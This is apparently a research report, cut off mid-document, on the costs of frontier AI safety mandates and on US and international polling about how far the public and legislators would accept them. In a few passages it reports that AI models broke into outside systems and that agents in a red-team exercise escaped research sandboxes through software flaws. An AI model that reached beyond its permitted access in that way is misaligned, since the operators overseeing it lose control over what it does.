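# Public and Legislative Legitimacy of Costly Frontier AI Safety Mandates

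## What is a costly AI safety mandate, and what would make it legitimate?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and people use them to write software, do research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Those abilities can also do damage. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Most of these break-ins happened during the companies' own tests.

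A costly AI safety mandate is a legal duty to take safety measures that require money or time, or reduce performance. Existing laws in California and the European Union mostly require frontier developers to explain how they manage severe risks. Stricter measures now under discussion include compulsory audits, power for a regulator to block a release, and a halt to training. Whether such a law passes, and whether it survives once people feel its costs, depends partly on its legitimacy. A law is legitimate when people, even those who dislike it, believe that the right body made it in the right way and that they ought to obey it.

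### What a law could require

| Measure | What the developer must do | Main cost | Who pays first | Who pays last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Publish how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them | Staff time | The developer | Almost nobody, if the text describes what the company already does |
| Incident reports | Tell a regulator when a model or safeguard fails dangerously | Staff time, bad publicity, lawsuits | The developer | Shareholders |
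| Independent audit | Open models, data and staff to outside assessors | Fees, staff time, risk to trade secrets | The developer | Customers, through prices |
| Security standard | Guard the model against theft and keep it away from outside systems | Money, slower research | The developer | Customers, through prices and later products |
| Approval before release | Wait for a regulator's consent | Delay | The developer and customers in the queue | Anyone the product would have helped |
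| Shutdown capability | Be able to stop a running model quickly | Engineering, interrupted service | The developer | Users whose work stops |
| Pause | Stop training or release for a time | Delay, idle equipment, a lost lead | The developer and its investors | Anyone who would have benefited sooner |

Framework requirements place little burden on companies, partly because a company can satisfy the law with a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the California and EU rules and applies above their training-compute thresholds. The company keeps its own Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic also wrote one document for California's statute and kept another for its own use. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk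 report that a determined company would find hard to game. Keeping two documents doesn't prove bad faith, but legislators may be reading the less important one.

Audits are a bigger burden on developers, probably more because of the access they require than because of the fees. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is 24 person-months of work, which is very little for a frontier developer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it another way. Mowshowitz calls employee-like access "expensive and annoying" even for a company with nothing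 shameful to hide, because it still has intellectual property to protect.

Estimates of what a security standard will cost can be far off. Before OpenAI cut its training runs off from the internet, Steven Adler, a former researcher at the company, argued that disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for one company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his objection and says that OpenAI later built a large stored copy of web content for its models to train against. This was less drastic than the step Adler had in mind, and the researchers did not have to relocate. Cost estimates made before anyone has tried to comply therefore deserve some suspicion, even when they are honest.

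When a mandate requires approval before release, the main burden is delay rather than expense. The United States saw an informal version in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, approving access customer by customer over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A regulator with standing power to approve releases would have a reason to lean towards delay. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book on American regulatory agencies, describes how officials who license medicines saw a drug that harmed babies, as thalidomide did, as a catastrophe. They did not see the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved in the same way, because nobody could identify those patients.

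A shutdown capability costs little until someone uses it. OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company pays for the engineering, but the cost of an actual shutdown would fall on whoever was relying on the model at that moment. That cost rises as hospitals, banks and software firms come to depend on these systems.

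### The developers' own pauses

Two companies paused parts of their own work in the autumn of 2026, which gives a rough idea of what a compulsory pause would involve.

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models until October 1 because a research model had exploited a configuration error on September 20 and gained limited access to the internet. During the 11-day pause, the company tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services that let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Engineers repaired the flaws before training resumed. This was OpenAI's second halt in two months. In August it had held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage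 of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also concedes that its safety reviews "slow the pace of model releases".

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Much of the cost was in staff who would otherwise have been making the next model more capable. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others,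 including some senior leaders, were to follow. Amodei regards six weeks as substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind.

The cost of Anthropic's delay is hard to verify from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but this is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The post's much stronger point is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The delay is very likely real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But its length and purpose rest on the company's word,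 whereas under a mandate someone else would set the date and check it.

A company that pauses alone loses ground to every rival. A law that bound all American developers would keep them from losing ground to one another, so a pause would reduce only their lead over developers abroad. Estimates based on the voluntary pauses therefore probably overstate how much any one company would lose under a domestic mandate of the same length.

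### A dollar a user, and a wait that nobody can price

Some of these costs are easy to divide among the people who pay them. If a hypothetical mandate cost the industry $1 billion a year and companies passed all of it on evenly to a billion users, each user would pay $1 a year, or about 8 cents a month. If most users paid nothing and the companies recovered the money from 50 million subscribers, each subscriber would pay $20 a year. If competition kept companies from raising prices, shareholders would absorb the cost.

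For a delay the sum looks just as simple:

cost of delay = number of users × extra value per user per week × weeks of delay

If a better model is worth an extra 10 cents a week to each of a billion users, a six-week delay costs $600 million. At $10 a week, it costs $60 billion. Nobody can say which figure is nearer, because the extra value depends on how much a model that doesn't exist yet would improve on one that people already have. The average also hides the cases that matter most. A six-week wait for a better assistant is trivial for nearly everyone, but it may not be for a patient. Amodei raises this point against his own case for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

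Even the length of a delay is uncertain, because starting a training run six weeks late need not make everything afterwards six weeks late. Research continues in the meantime, and competitors keep working. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is roughly right, the public gave up very little and gained very little safety from the postponement itself, whatever the security work achieved. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement, while Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. "A pause" could therefore mean a delay of days or of years, so a survey question or bill that uses the word without giving a length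 leaves out most of what the public would give up.

### Legitimacy, support and compliance

Legitimacy has two senses. The first is a belief, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, treats it as the quality of an authority that leads people to regard it as appropriate, proper and just, and so to feel that they ought to defer to its decisions. The second is a moral standing, which those methods cannot measure. It concerns whether the authority has the right to impose the rule, whatever anyone believes. People can be persuaded by propaganda to believe in a rule that nobody had the right to make, and most people can be outraged by a rule that is well founded.

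Support is also different from legitimacy. It means favouring a measure when asked, regardless of how someone behaves after losing the argument or having to pay for the measure. A software developer may oppose compulsory audits but accept the law as binding because it passed after an open debate, which is legitimacy without support. The staggered release of GPT-5.6 could easily produce support without legitimacy, since a person might welcome the caution but still question officials' right to choose the customers.

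Fear of a fine can make people comply with a rule even if they don't believe it is legitimate. Tyler argues that this belief matters in practice because authorities find it hard to influence people through power alone, and willing deference helps them most in times of scarcity, crisis and conflict. Power alone seems likely to work badly for frontier AI. A regulator learns most of what it knows about an unreleased model from the company that built it, and a company that regards the rule as an imposition can give the regulator a less detailed account.

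The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from having a say, through elections and other forms of participation, and output legitimacy comes from good results. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), argued that this left out what happens between the two, in what she calls the "black box" of governance. She named the missing part throughput legitimacy and judged it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. She summarizes the three as government by the people (input), for the people (output) and with the people (throughput).

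Output is the awkward one for AI safety. A seat-belt law can point to a falling count of road deaths. A law against rare disasters succeeds when nothing happens, and nothing also happens when the danger was never real. Meanwhile the costs are visible from the first invoice. Near-misses such as the break-ins of 2026 supply some evidence, which gives incident reports a value out of proportion to their price: they're among the few measures that could show the public what the dearer ones are for. Even so, a frontier mandate would have to rest more than most laws do on the say people had in it and on the conduct of the regulator. There is a limit to how far good procedure can carry it. Throughput legitimacy is indispensable but cannot replace the other two, Schmidt (2019) concludes in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*

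Psychologists study procedural justice as a person's own judgement of whether a process was fair. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides it into the fairness of the decision (whether people had a voice and the decision-maker was neutral) and the fairness of the treatment (whether the authority showed respect and earned trust). MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviews decades of research showing that citizens care enormously about process even when the outcome goes against them. He also calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because people who value being heard for its own sake are open to manipulation by an authority that listens politely but changes nothing. A consultation on AI rules could raise belief in the law in this way while adding little to its moral standing.

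Much of this research concerns people who dealt with a court or a police officer in person. The findings probably apply more directly to AI developers than to the public, because developers will meet AI regulators and hardly any voters will.

### Two audiences

The public can accept a mandate, but only legislators can enact one, and they also consider re-election, their party, the companies in their district, and the dozens of other bills competing for their time. A mandate may therefore satisfy one group but not the other.

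The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained much of this gap by asking who pays for a policy and who gains. His scheme gives four kinds of politics, here with illustrative AI policies:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest group politics: a fight between AI companies and publishers over payment for training data | Client politics: a tax break for data centres |
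| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: compulsory audits of frontier models | Majoritarian politics: a tax-funded public laboratory for testing AI |

A safety mandate sits at the bottom left. A handful of companies would pay for it, and each has lawyers, lobbyists and a strong reason to follow every amendment. The benefit, a somewhat lower chance of disaster, is shared among so many people that few have reason to learn what the bill contains, let alone campaign for it. The name "entrepreneurial" refers to the politician or campaigner who must first organise those people. Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text, uses American gun law as its example. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks at gun shows, but Congress defeated the proposal several times. Future victims of gun violence cannot organise because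 they don't yet know they will be victims, and neither do future victims of an AI disaster.

Cameron allows that politicians do heed an unorganised public when they expect it to become angry enough to vote on the issue, and when voters could trace the harm back to them. An issue's salience, meaning how much it affects people's votes, therefore matters more to a legislator than how many people support it in a poll.

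Wilson's scheme has two weaknesses. Often nobody knows in advance how the costs will fall, an objection DeLong takes from another reviewer. Cameron adds that the distribution isn't fixed, because politics shapes it. The $1 billion mandate can be described as a heavy charge on a few rich companies or as a dollar a head for a billion people, and each side will choose the description that suits it. The harm from long delays really does spread, to customers and patients who are as unorganised as the people the law would protect. Companies have an incentive to speak for those customers and patients, and they will sometimes be right.

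The scheme also does not readily predict that a company would ask for a law that imposes costs on it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants frontier developers to have binding duties like those in aviation and medicines, and he presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments. A law would make his rivals bear costs that his company now bears alone, which is a respectable commercial reason to want one and compatible with sincere worry about the risk. Tech Trenches treats his call as a familiar one from a company with shares to sell. A legislator may not care much which reading is correct, since either way one of the organised companies that would bear the costs no longer opposes the bill. Members of the public have more reason to care, because they would be trusting a rule that a regulated company helped to design.

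## Do people still support AI safety mandates when a cost is named?

Americans are suspicious of AI rules that AI companies help to write. When the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 about the regulations the industry had proposed for itself, 43% said the proposals mainly benefit the companies and 9% said they mainly protect the public. Most still support regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of the same sample would make companies publish their safety test results, and 89% would require an independent review before the most powerful systems go into use. Four in five would let the federal government block a risky release.

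None of those questions mentioned a cost, and support barely varied with how much the measures would cost. Blocking a release is far more expensive than publishing test results, yet it drew only nine points less support. The answer options also inflated support slightly, since support and opposition add up to 100%, leaving no room for people who didn't know. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American campaign group Demand Progress, includes a similar question with an "unsure" option. Asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure.

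### Slower development

Pollsters most often name delay as the cost. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a 2025 national survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules even if AI advanced more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Support for the rules was almost as high among Republicans (79%) as among Democrats (88%). Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. A year later, after a summer of AI break-ins, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% against.

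Support is lower when the question describes stricter rules or includes a better argument for the other side. In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of voters chose strict rules to make AI safe and fair even at the expense of innovation, and 20% chose fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are. "Strict" implies more regulation, and that wording alone may explain part of the 20-point difference from Gallup's result.

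A bigger problem with all of these questions is that slower development is a poor test of what people would give up, because most of them want it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think development is too fast and only 8% think it is too slow. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel in September 2026. To someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, "even if it slows down AI development" describes a benefit of the policy.

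Quinnipiac's own figures show how little the clause tests. The poll also asked what American companies should do about the pace of development. According to El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Egyptian news report on the poll, 30% said to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, 47% said to slow down, 14% said to keep the present pace and 5% said to speed up. So only the last two groups, 19% of the sample, would have given up anything they wanted. From the poll's totals, we can tell only that between about a quarter and all of that 19% still supported the safety standards. About 14% of the whole sample did not back the standards, counting people with no opinion, and anywhere from none to all of them could have come from the 19%.

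Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, tried to test the effect of a cost by asking about the same principles with and without one. Support barely changed. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86% still rated verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% rated accountability important even if it exposed companies to lawsuits. But respondents were rating importance, so they could call every principle important without giving up any of them.

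### Falling behind China

Losing the lead in AI is a more serious test of support because people value the lead. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a CBS News and YouGov survey from that same month in which most respondents wanted America to develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down, two wishes people can hold together until they have to choose.

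Most voters still choose regulation when a poll names a cost. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if it could hand China the lead, but gives no percentage. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Voters in a Narrative Strategies poll preferred moving "carefully" to moving "quickly" by 68% to 25%. These last two questions are a weaker test than Swartz's, because a person can prioritise safety or caution while assuming that America will stay ahead anyway.

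People are more divided over giving up national control than over slowing AI development. In Fathom's survey, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, until its risks were better understood. But people split 49% to 41% between coordinating internationally and keeping full American control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the country to give up control. In a May 2026 survey described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

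By mid-2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, had found that a plurality of Americans considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger than rapid development at home. The group concluded that the Chinese threat could reduce support for restrictions, though only a minority still favored rapid development. Opponents of a mandate would certainly cite the Chinese threat, and that argument would probably work better against a treaty than against a domestic law.

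The main results compare only roughly, because the samples and the wording differ:

| Survey | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No stated cost** | | | |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Support or oppose independent review before deployment | 89% to 11% |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should companies have to prove safety before release? | 76% to 12% |
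| **Slower development** | | | |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | National sample of adults | Keep safety rules, or develop as fast as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Support or oppose independent standards that may slow AI | 86% to 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules, or fewer rules to promote innovation | 62% to 20% |
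| Rutgers, August 2026 | Adults | Strict regulation, or minimal regulation | 59% to 25% |
| **A lost lead** | | | |
| Swartz (Change Research), April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, or the lead over China | Majority for rules |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos), September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Safe development, or staying ahead | 73% to 23% |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | 1,033 registered voters | Move carefully, or move quickly to lead | 68% to 25% |
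| **Lost national control** | | | |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | 2,036 people | International coordination, or full American control | 49% to 41% |

### How the alternative changes the answer

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. At least 42% of the sample therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. Quoting the 63% alone could suggest that the country is ready to prohibit frontier AI, when most of these voters preferred standards to a ban.

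Support for banning local data centres followed the same pattern. It was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with guardrails.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for standards over no regulation. The 78% is the least useful figure because hardly anyone wants no regulation, so almost any rule would be more popular. Voluntary action by the companies is a more realistic alternative, and President Trump and Silicon Valley executives agreed on it in September 2026 in place of new federal rules. Respondents preferred compulsory review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Those margins are still large, but only half of voters under 35 preferred compulsory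 review.

The institute argues for caution in AI development, so its questions deserve a close reading. It says its pairs set each option against its strongest objection. In the main question, however, the standards option offered protection against bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for anything illegal. Neither description mentioned a price or a delay. The respondents came from web panels that people volunteer to join. The institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but this can't correct for other factors that lead people to sign up.

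The AI Policy Institute's results have at least been steady. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a similar choice that the institute offered in early 2025, when 73% chose the mandate and 7% chose no regulation. The institute's *New Polling* reports 81% and 6% in states with competitive Senate races in spring 2026. But the 2025 mandate also required approval from a government board before deployment, which is much more expensive than following a standard, and it drew almost the same support as the later version. People seem to have been answering whether they wanted AI companies under some control, and the form of control seems to have made little difference to them.

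### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate the effect of each feature. In December 2025 they recruited 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways: whether the aim was people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

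A proposal's aim affected respondents' choices about four times as much as either of the other features. Respondents chose proposals with a safety aim about 56% of the time and those with an innovation aim about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The gap implies that when the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about six times in ten.

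Six in ten is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than the 80% to 9% in Gallup's survey. The two results are compatible. The experiment had no "unsure" option, so undecided people split between the two sides. It also covered countries where the preference is weaker than in the United States. And people who chose innovation were still choosing a form of regulation, and nothing suggested that their choice would make anyone less safe. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

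The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it fell just short of statistical significance. China also had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation, 5.59 out of 7, so a public can want AI regulated without clearly wanting it slowed for safety. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms to governments to write the rules. Majority support for a government safety mandate in the United States or Britain is therefore a poor guide to opinion in other countries.

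Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite group who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. The elite group favoured safety over innovation less strongly than ordinary respondents did, and government over technology firms more strongly. Legislators and their advisers come mostly from this part of society, so they may find the case for innovation more persuasive than their voters do. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, and the elite respondents are at best a rough proxy for legislators.

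The experiment's main weakness as evidence about costly mandates is that no proposal carried a price, a delay, a lost job or a penalty, and none was specifically about frontier models. A respondent could choose safety nine times without giving anything up.

### The costs that pollsters have left out

None of these surveys names an amount the respondent's household would pay, a job someone would lose because of the mandate, or a medical treatment the mandate would delay. Searches found no survey that names a household price or a delayed treatment, though one may exist. Fathom's survey came closest. Axios lists "increased costs for taxpayers" among that survey's trade-offs but mentions no amount. Any claim about how people would respond if pollsters named these costs is therefore an inference, and the inference differs for each cost.

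Naming a cost to households would probably reduce support for AI safety mandates, perhaps sharply. In a 2025 poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, only 38% of Americans said they would pay a carbon fee of even $1 a month. An AI mandate isn't quite comparable, since developers would pay first, and people who distrust them may assume they can afford it. A cost of $1 per user per year might never become an issue, but a $20 rise in a subscription would give opponents something concrete to campaign on.

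The prospect of lost jobs might not reduce support for a mandate, because many people expect AI itself to take jobs. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents who want workers protected could easily see a slower rollout as job protection. Opponents would have to identify particular workers who would lose work, such as people building a data centre, and persuade everyone else that the mandate was to blame.

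Of the three costs, a delayed medical treatment seems the most likely to weaken support for mandates. In a 2026 survey described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 57% thought AI would benefit medical research, more than for any other field. When Narrative Strategies asked voters which benefits would matter most to them personally, better medical or scientific research came top with 33%, one point ahead of easier access to information. Most people seem happy to accept "slower innovation" in the abstract, but they might answer differently if a pollster asked about a cancer drug arriving a year late. Supporters could reply that a rule for frontier models need not delay narrower medical systems, but that is harder to explain than a patient's wait for treatment.

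A conjoint experiment could test all this cheaply by describing one mandate and randomly varying its monthly price ($0, $1, $5 or $20) and how long it delays new treatments (not at all, six weeks or a year). The results would show the price or delay at which the mandate loses majority support, if it does.

### Distrust of the companies, and of everyone else

Distrust of AI companies probably makes people more willing to impose costs on them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In Gallup's survey, only 16% would let each company write its own rules. The public will be inclined to disbelieve a developer that warns of ruinous compliance costs.

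Answers about trust also depend on wording. When Fathom asked whom people trusted to govern AI, 61% named tech companies, compared with 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. This seems to contradict Quinnipiac's result, most likely because people who hear "tech companies" think of firms whose products they use every day, while people who hear "leaders of AI companies" think of a few very rich men they have seen on the news. Fathom's respondents trusted independent experts most, at 71%, and 72% of Gallup's respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

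Distrust of AI companies does not automatically become trust in government. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either the Democrats or the Republicans. In Verasight's survey, four in five respondents would let the federal government block a risky system. But when asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and a company, 49%, just short of a majority, chose the government, 16% chose the company, and 35% weren't sure. This second question comes closest of any in these surveys to measuring legitimacy, because it concerns who ought to decide when the two disagree. No pollster asked people on the losing side whether they would accept the decision.

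### How deep the majorities go

Some of the support may come from agreement bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. *The AI Safety Majority* reports its highest support, between 82% and 86%, for statements that voters could only agree or disagree with, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. A common remedy is to ask about both a statement and its opposite. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), respondents rated the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" from 1 to 7, then rated the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". The researchers reversed the second score and averaged the two with a third item, in favour of public campaigns to slow AI. Someone who agreed completely with both regulation statements would score 7 and 1, which average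 to a neutral 4. Agreeing completely with the third item as well would raise the average to 5, so some agreement bias remains.

Agreement bias can't explain most of the support for AI rules, however. Gallup had people choose between two opposing positions, so there was no single statement to agree with, and 80% still chose the safety rules. In AI Policy Institute polling, 65% of voters supported formal review before release when asked whether they supported or opposed it, and 68% chose review like that for new drugs when the alternative was a lighter touch. The wording wasn't identical, but if agreement bias were raising support much, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

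The public's limited knowledge of AI is a more serious worry. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), published by a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, calls Americans' knowledge of the technology "broad, but not deep". In that survey, 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Yet many people with the same limited knowledge must have supported giving the government power to block a release.

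Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were more supportive of regulation than the rest, which suggests that ignorance doesn't explain the support. Heavy use seems to have a different effect from knowledge. Fathom's "super-users", who were more often young, male and slightly more Republican, were the most willing to give up governance for speed. As more people come to rely on AI every day, they will feel the effects of a delay more directly, and the present majorities could shrink for that reason alone.

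The strongest case that these majorities are shallow combines several findings. People support cheap and expensive measures at nearly the same rate. They want both strict rules and a lead over China. Their support for a ban falls by two thirds when they are also offered a milder option. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, participants picked whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, which suggests that many of them chose almost at random. In March 2026, AI ranked only 30th out of 40 issues in importance to voters, although it was rising faster than any other, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). On this reading, people are generally uneasy about AI and express this by supporting whatever policy a pollster names. A well-funded campaign about medical delays or higher prices could then turn many of them against these policies.

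Shallow opinions should change direction when the question changes, but here mostly only the level of support changes. Gallup, Quinnipiac, Rutgers and Reuters/Ipsos have no common stake in the answer, and each found more than twice as many people on the side of safety as on the other. Voters also preferred standards to a ban by three to one, so they were not just picking the most cautious option. Many people feel strongly about safety measures. 55% of Verasight's respondents "strongly" supported publishing test results, and 74% of Quinnipiac's called guardrails "very important". This argument is convincing about which way the public leans, and legislators can rely on that. It is less convincing about how much cost people would accept, because pollsters have not yet asked about the costs most likely to change their minds.

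## When have people accepted costly rules in other fields?

For more than a decade, climate researchers have told people what a policy would cost them each month and seen how many change their minds, which AI pollsters have not yet done. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, tested support for global climate treaties with a conjoint experiment, the method that Lundgren and Tallberg later used for AI rules. In summer 2012, the polling firm YouGov showed 8,500 adults in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States four pairs of imaginary treaties each and asked them to choose one from each pair. The treaties differed in their monthly cost to an average household, how countries would share the cost, how many countries joined, how much of the world's emissions those countries produced, who would check compliance,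 and the penalty for missing a target.

### What a higher price does

Cost had the largest effect on which treaty people chose. Bechtel and Scheve found that people were 10 percentage points less likely to choose a treaty costing 1% of GDP than one costing 0.5%. For an American household, that meant paying $107 a month instead of about $53. At 2% of GDP the drop was roughly 25 points, so the likelihood of choosing a treaty fell almost linearly as its cost rose. Because respondents had to pick one treaty from each pair, these figures measure how much a higher cost hurts a treaty against a rival, not how many people would accept either one.

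Other features could make up for a good deal of cost. A treaty with 160 member countries did 15 points better than one with 20. People preferred an independent commission to governments that check themselves, and a light penalty to a heavy one. *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a Stanford University summary of the research (Jordan, 2013), reports that better design raised American support from 29% to 47% and turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in the other three countries. An AI mandate that also bound foreign developers might gain support in the same way, although Americans' reluctance to give up national control would work against it.

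The same added cost can reduce support by very different amounts depending on the subject. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* describes a similar experiment, conducted with 1,751 American adults in April 2021, about paying to vaccinate the rest of the world. Compared with a cost of $1 per household, a cost of $5 reduced support by 7 points and a cost of $20 reduced it by 18, or nearly a point for each extra dollar. In the climate experiment, each extra dollar a month reduced Americans' support for a treaty by less than a fifth of a point.

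A gap this wide suggests that people judge a price partly against the other prices in the survey, though Americans may also value foreign vaccinations less than a stable climate. If so, $20 would look expensive in an experiment on AI mandates that offered prices from $0 to $20, and cheap in one that offered $20 to $100. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) reviewed research on climate policy and put the amount households would pay to cut emissions at around $80 a year, or less than $7 a month. Even the cheapest treaty that Bechtel and Scheve showed to Americans cost several times that.

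### Does it work, who loses, and do I lose?

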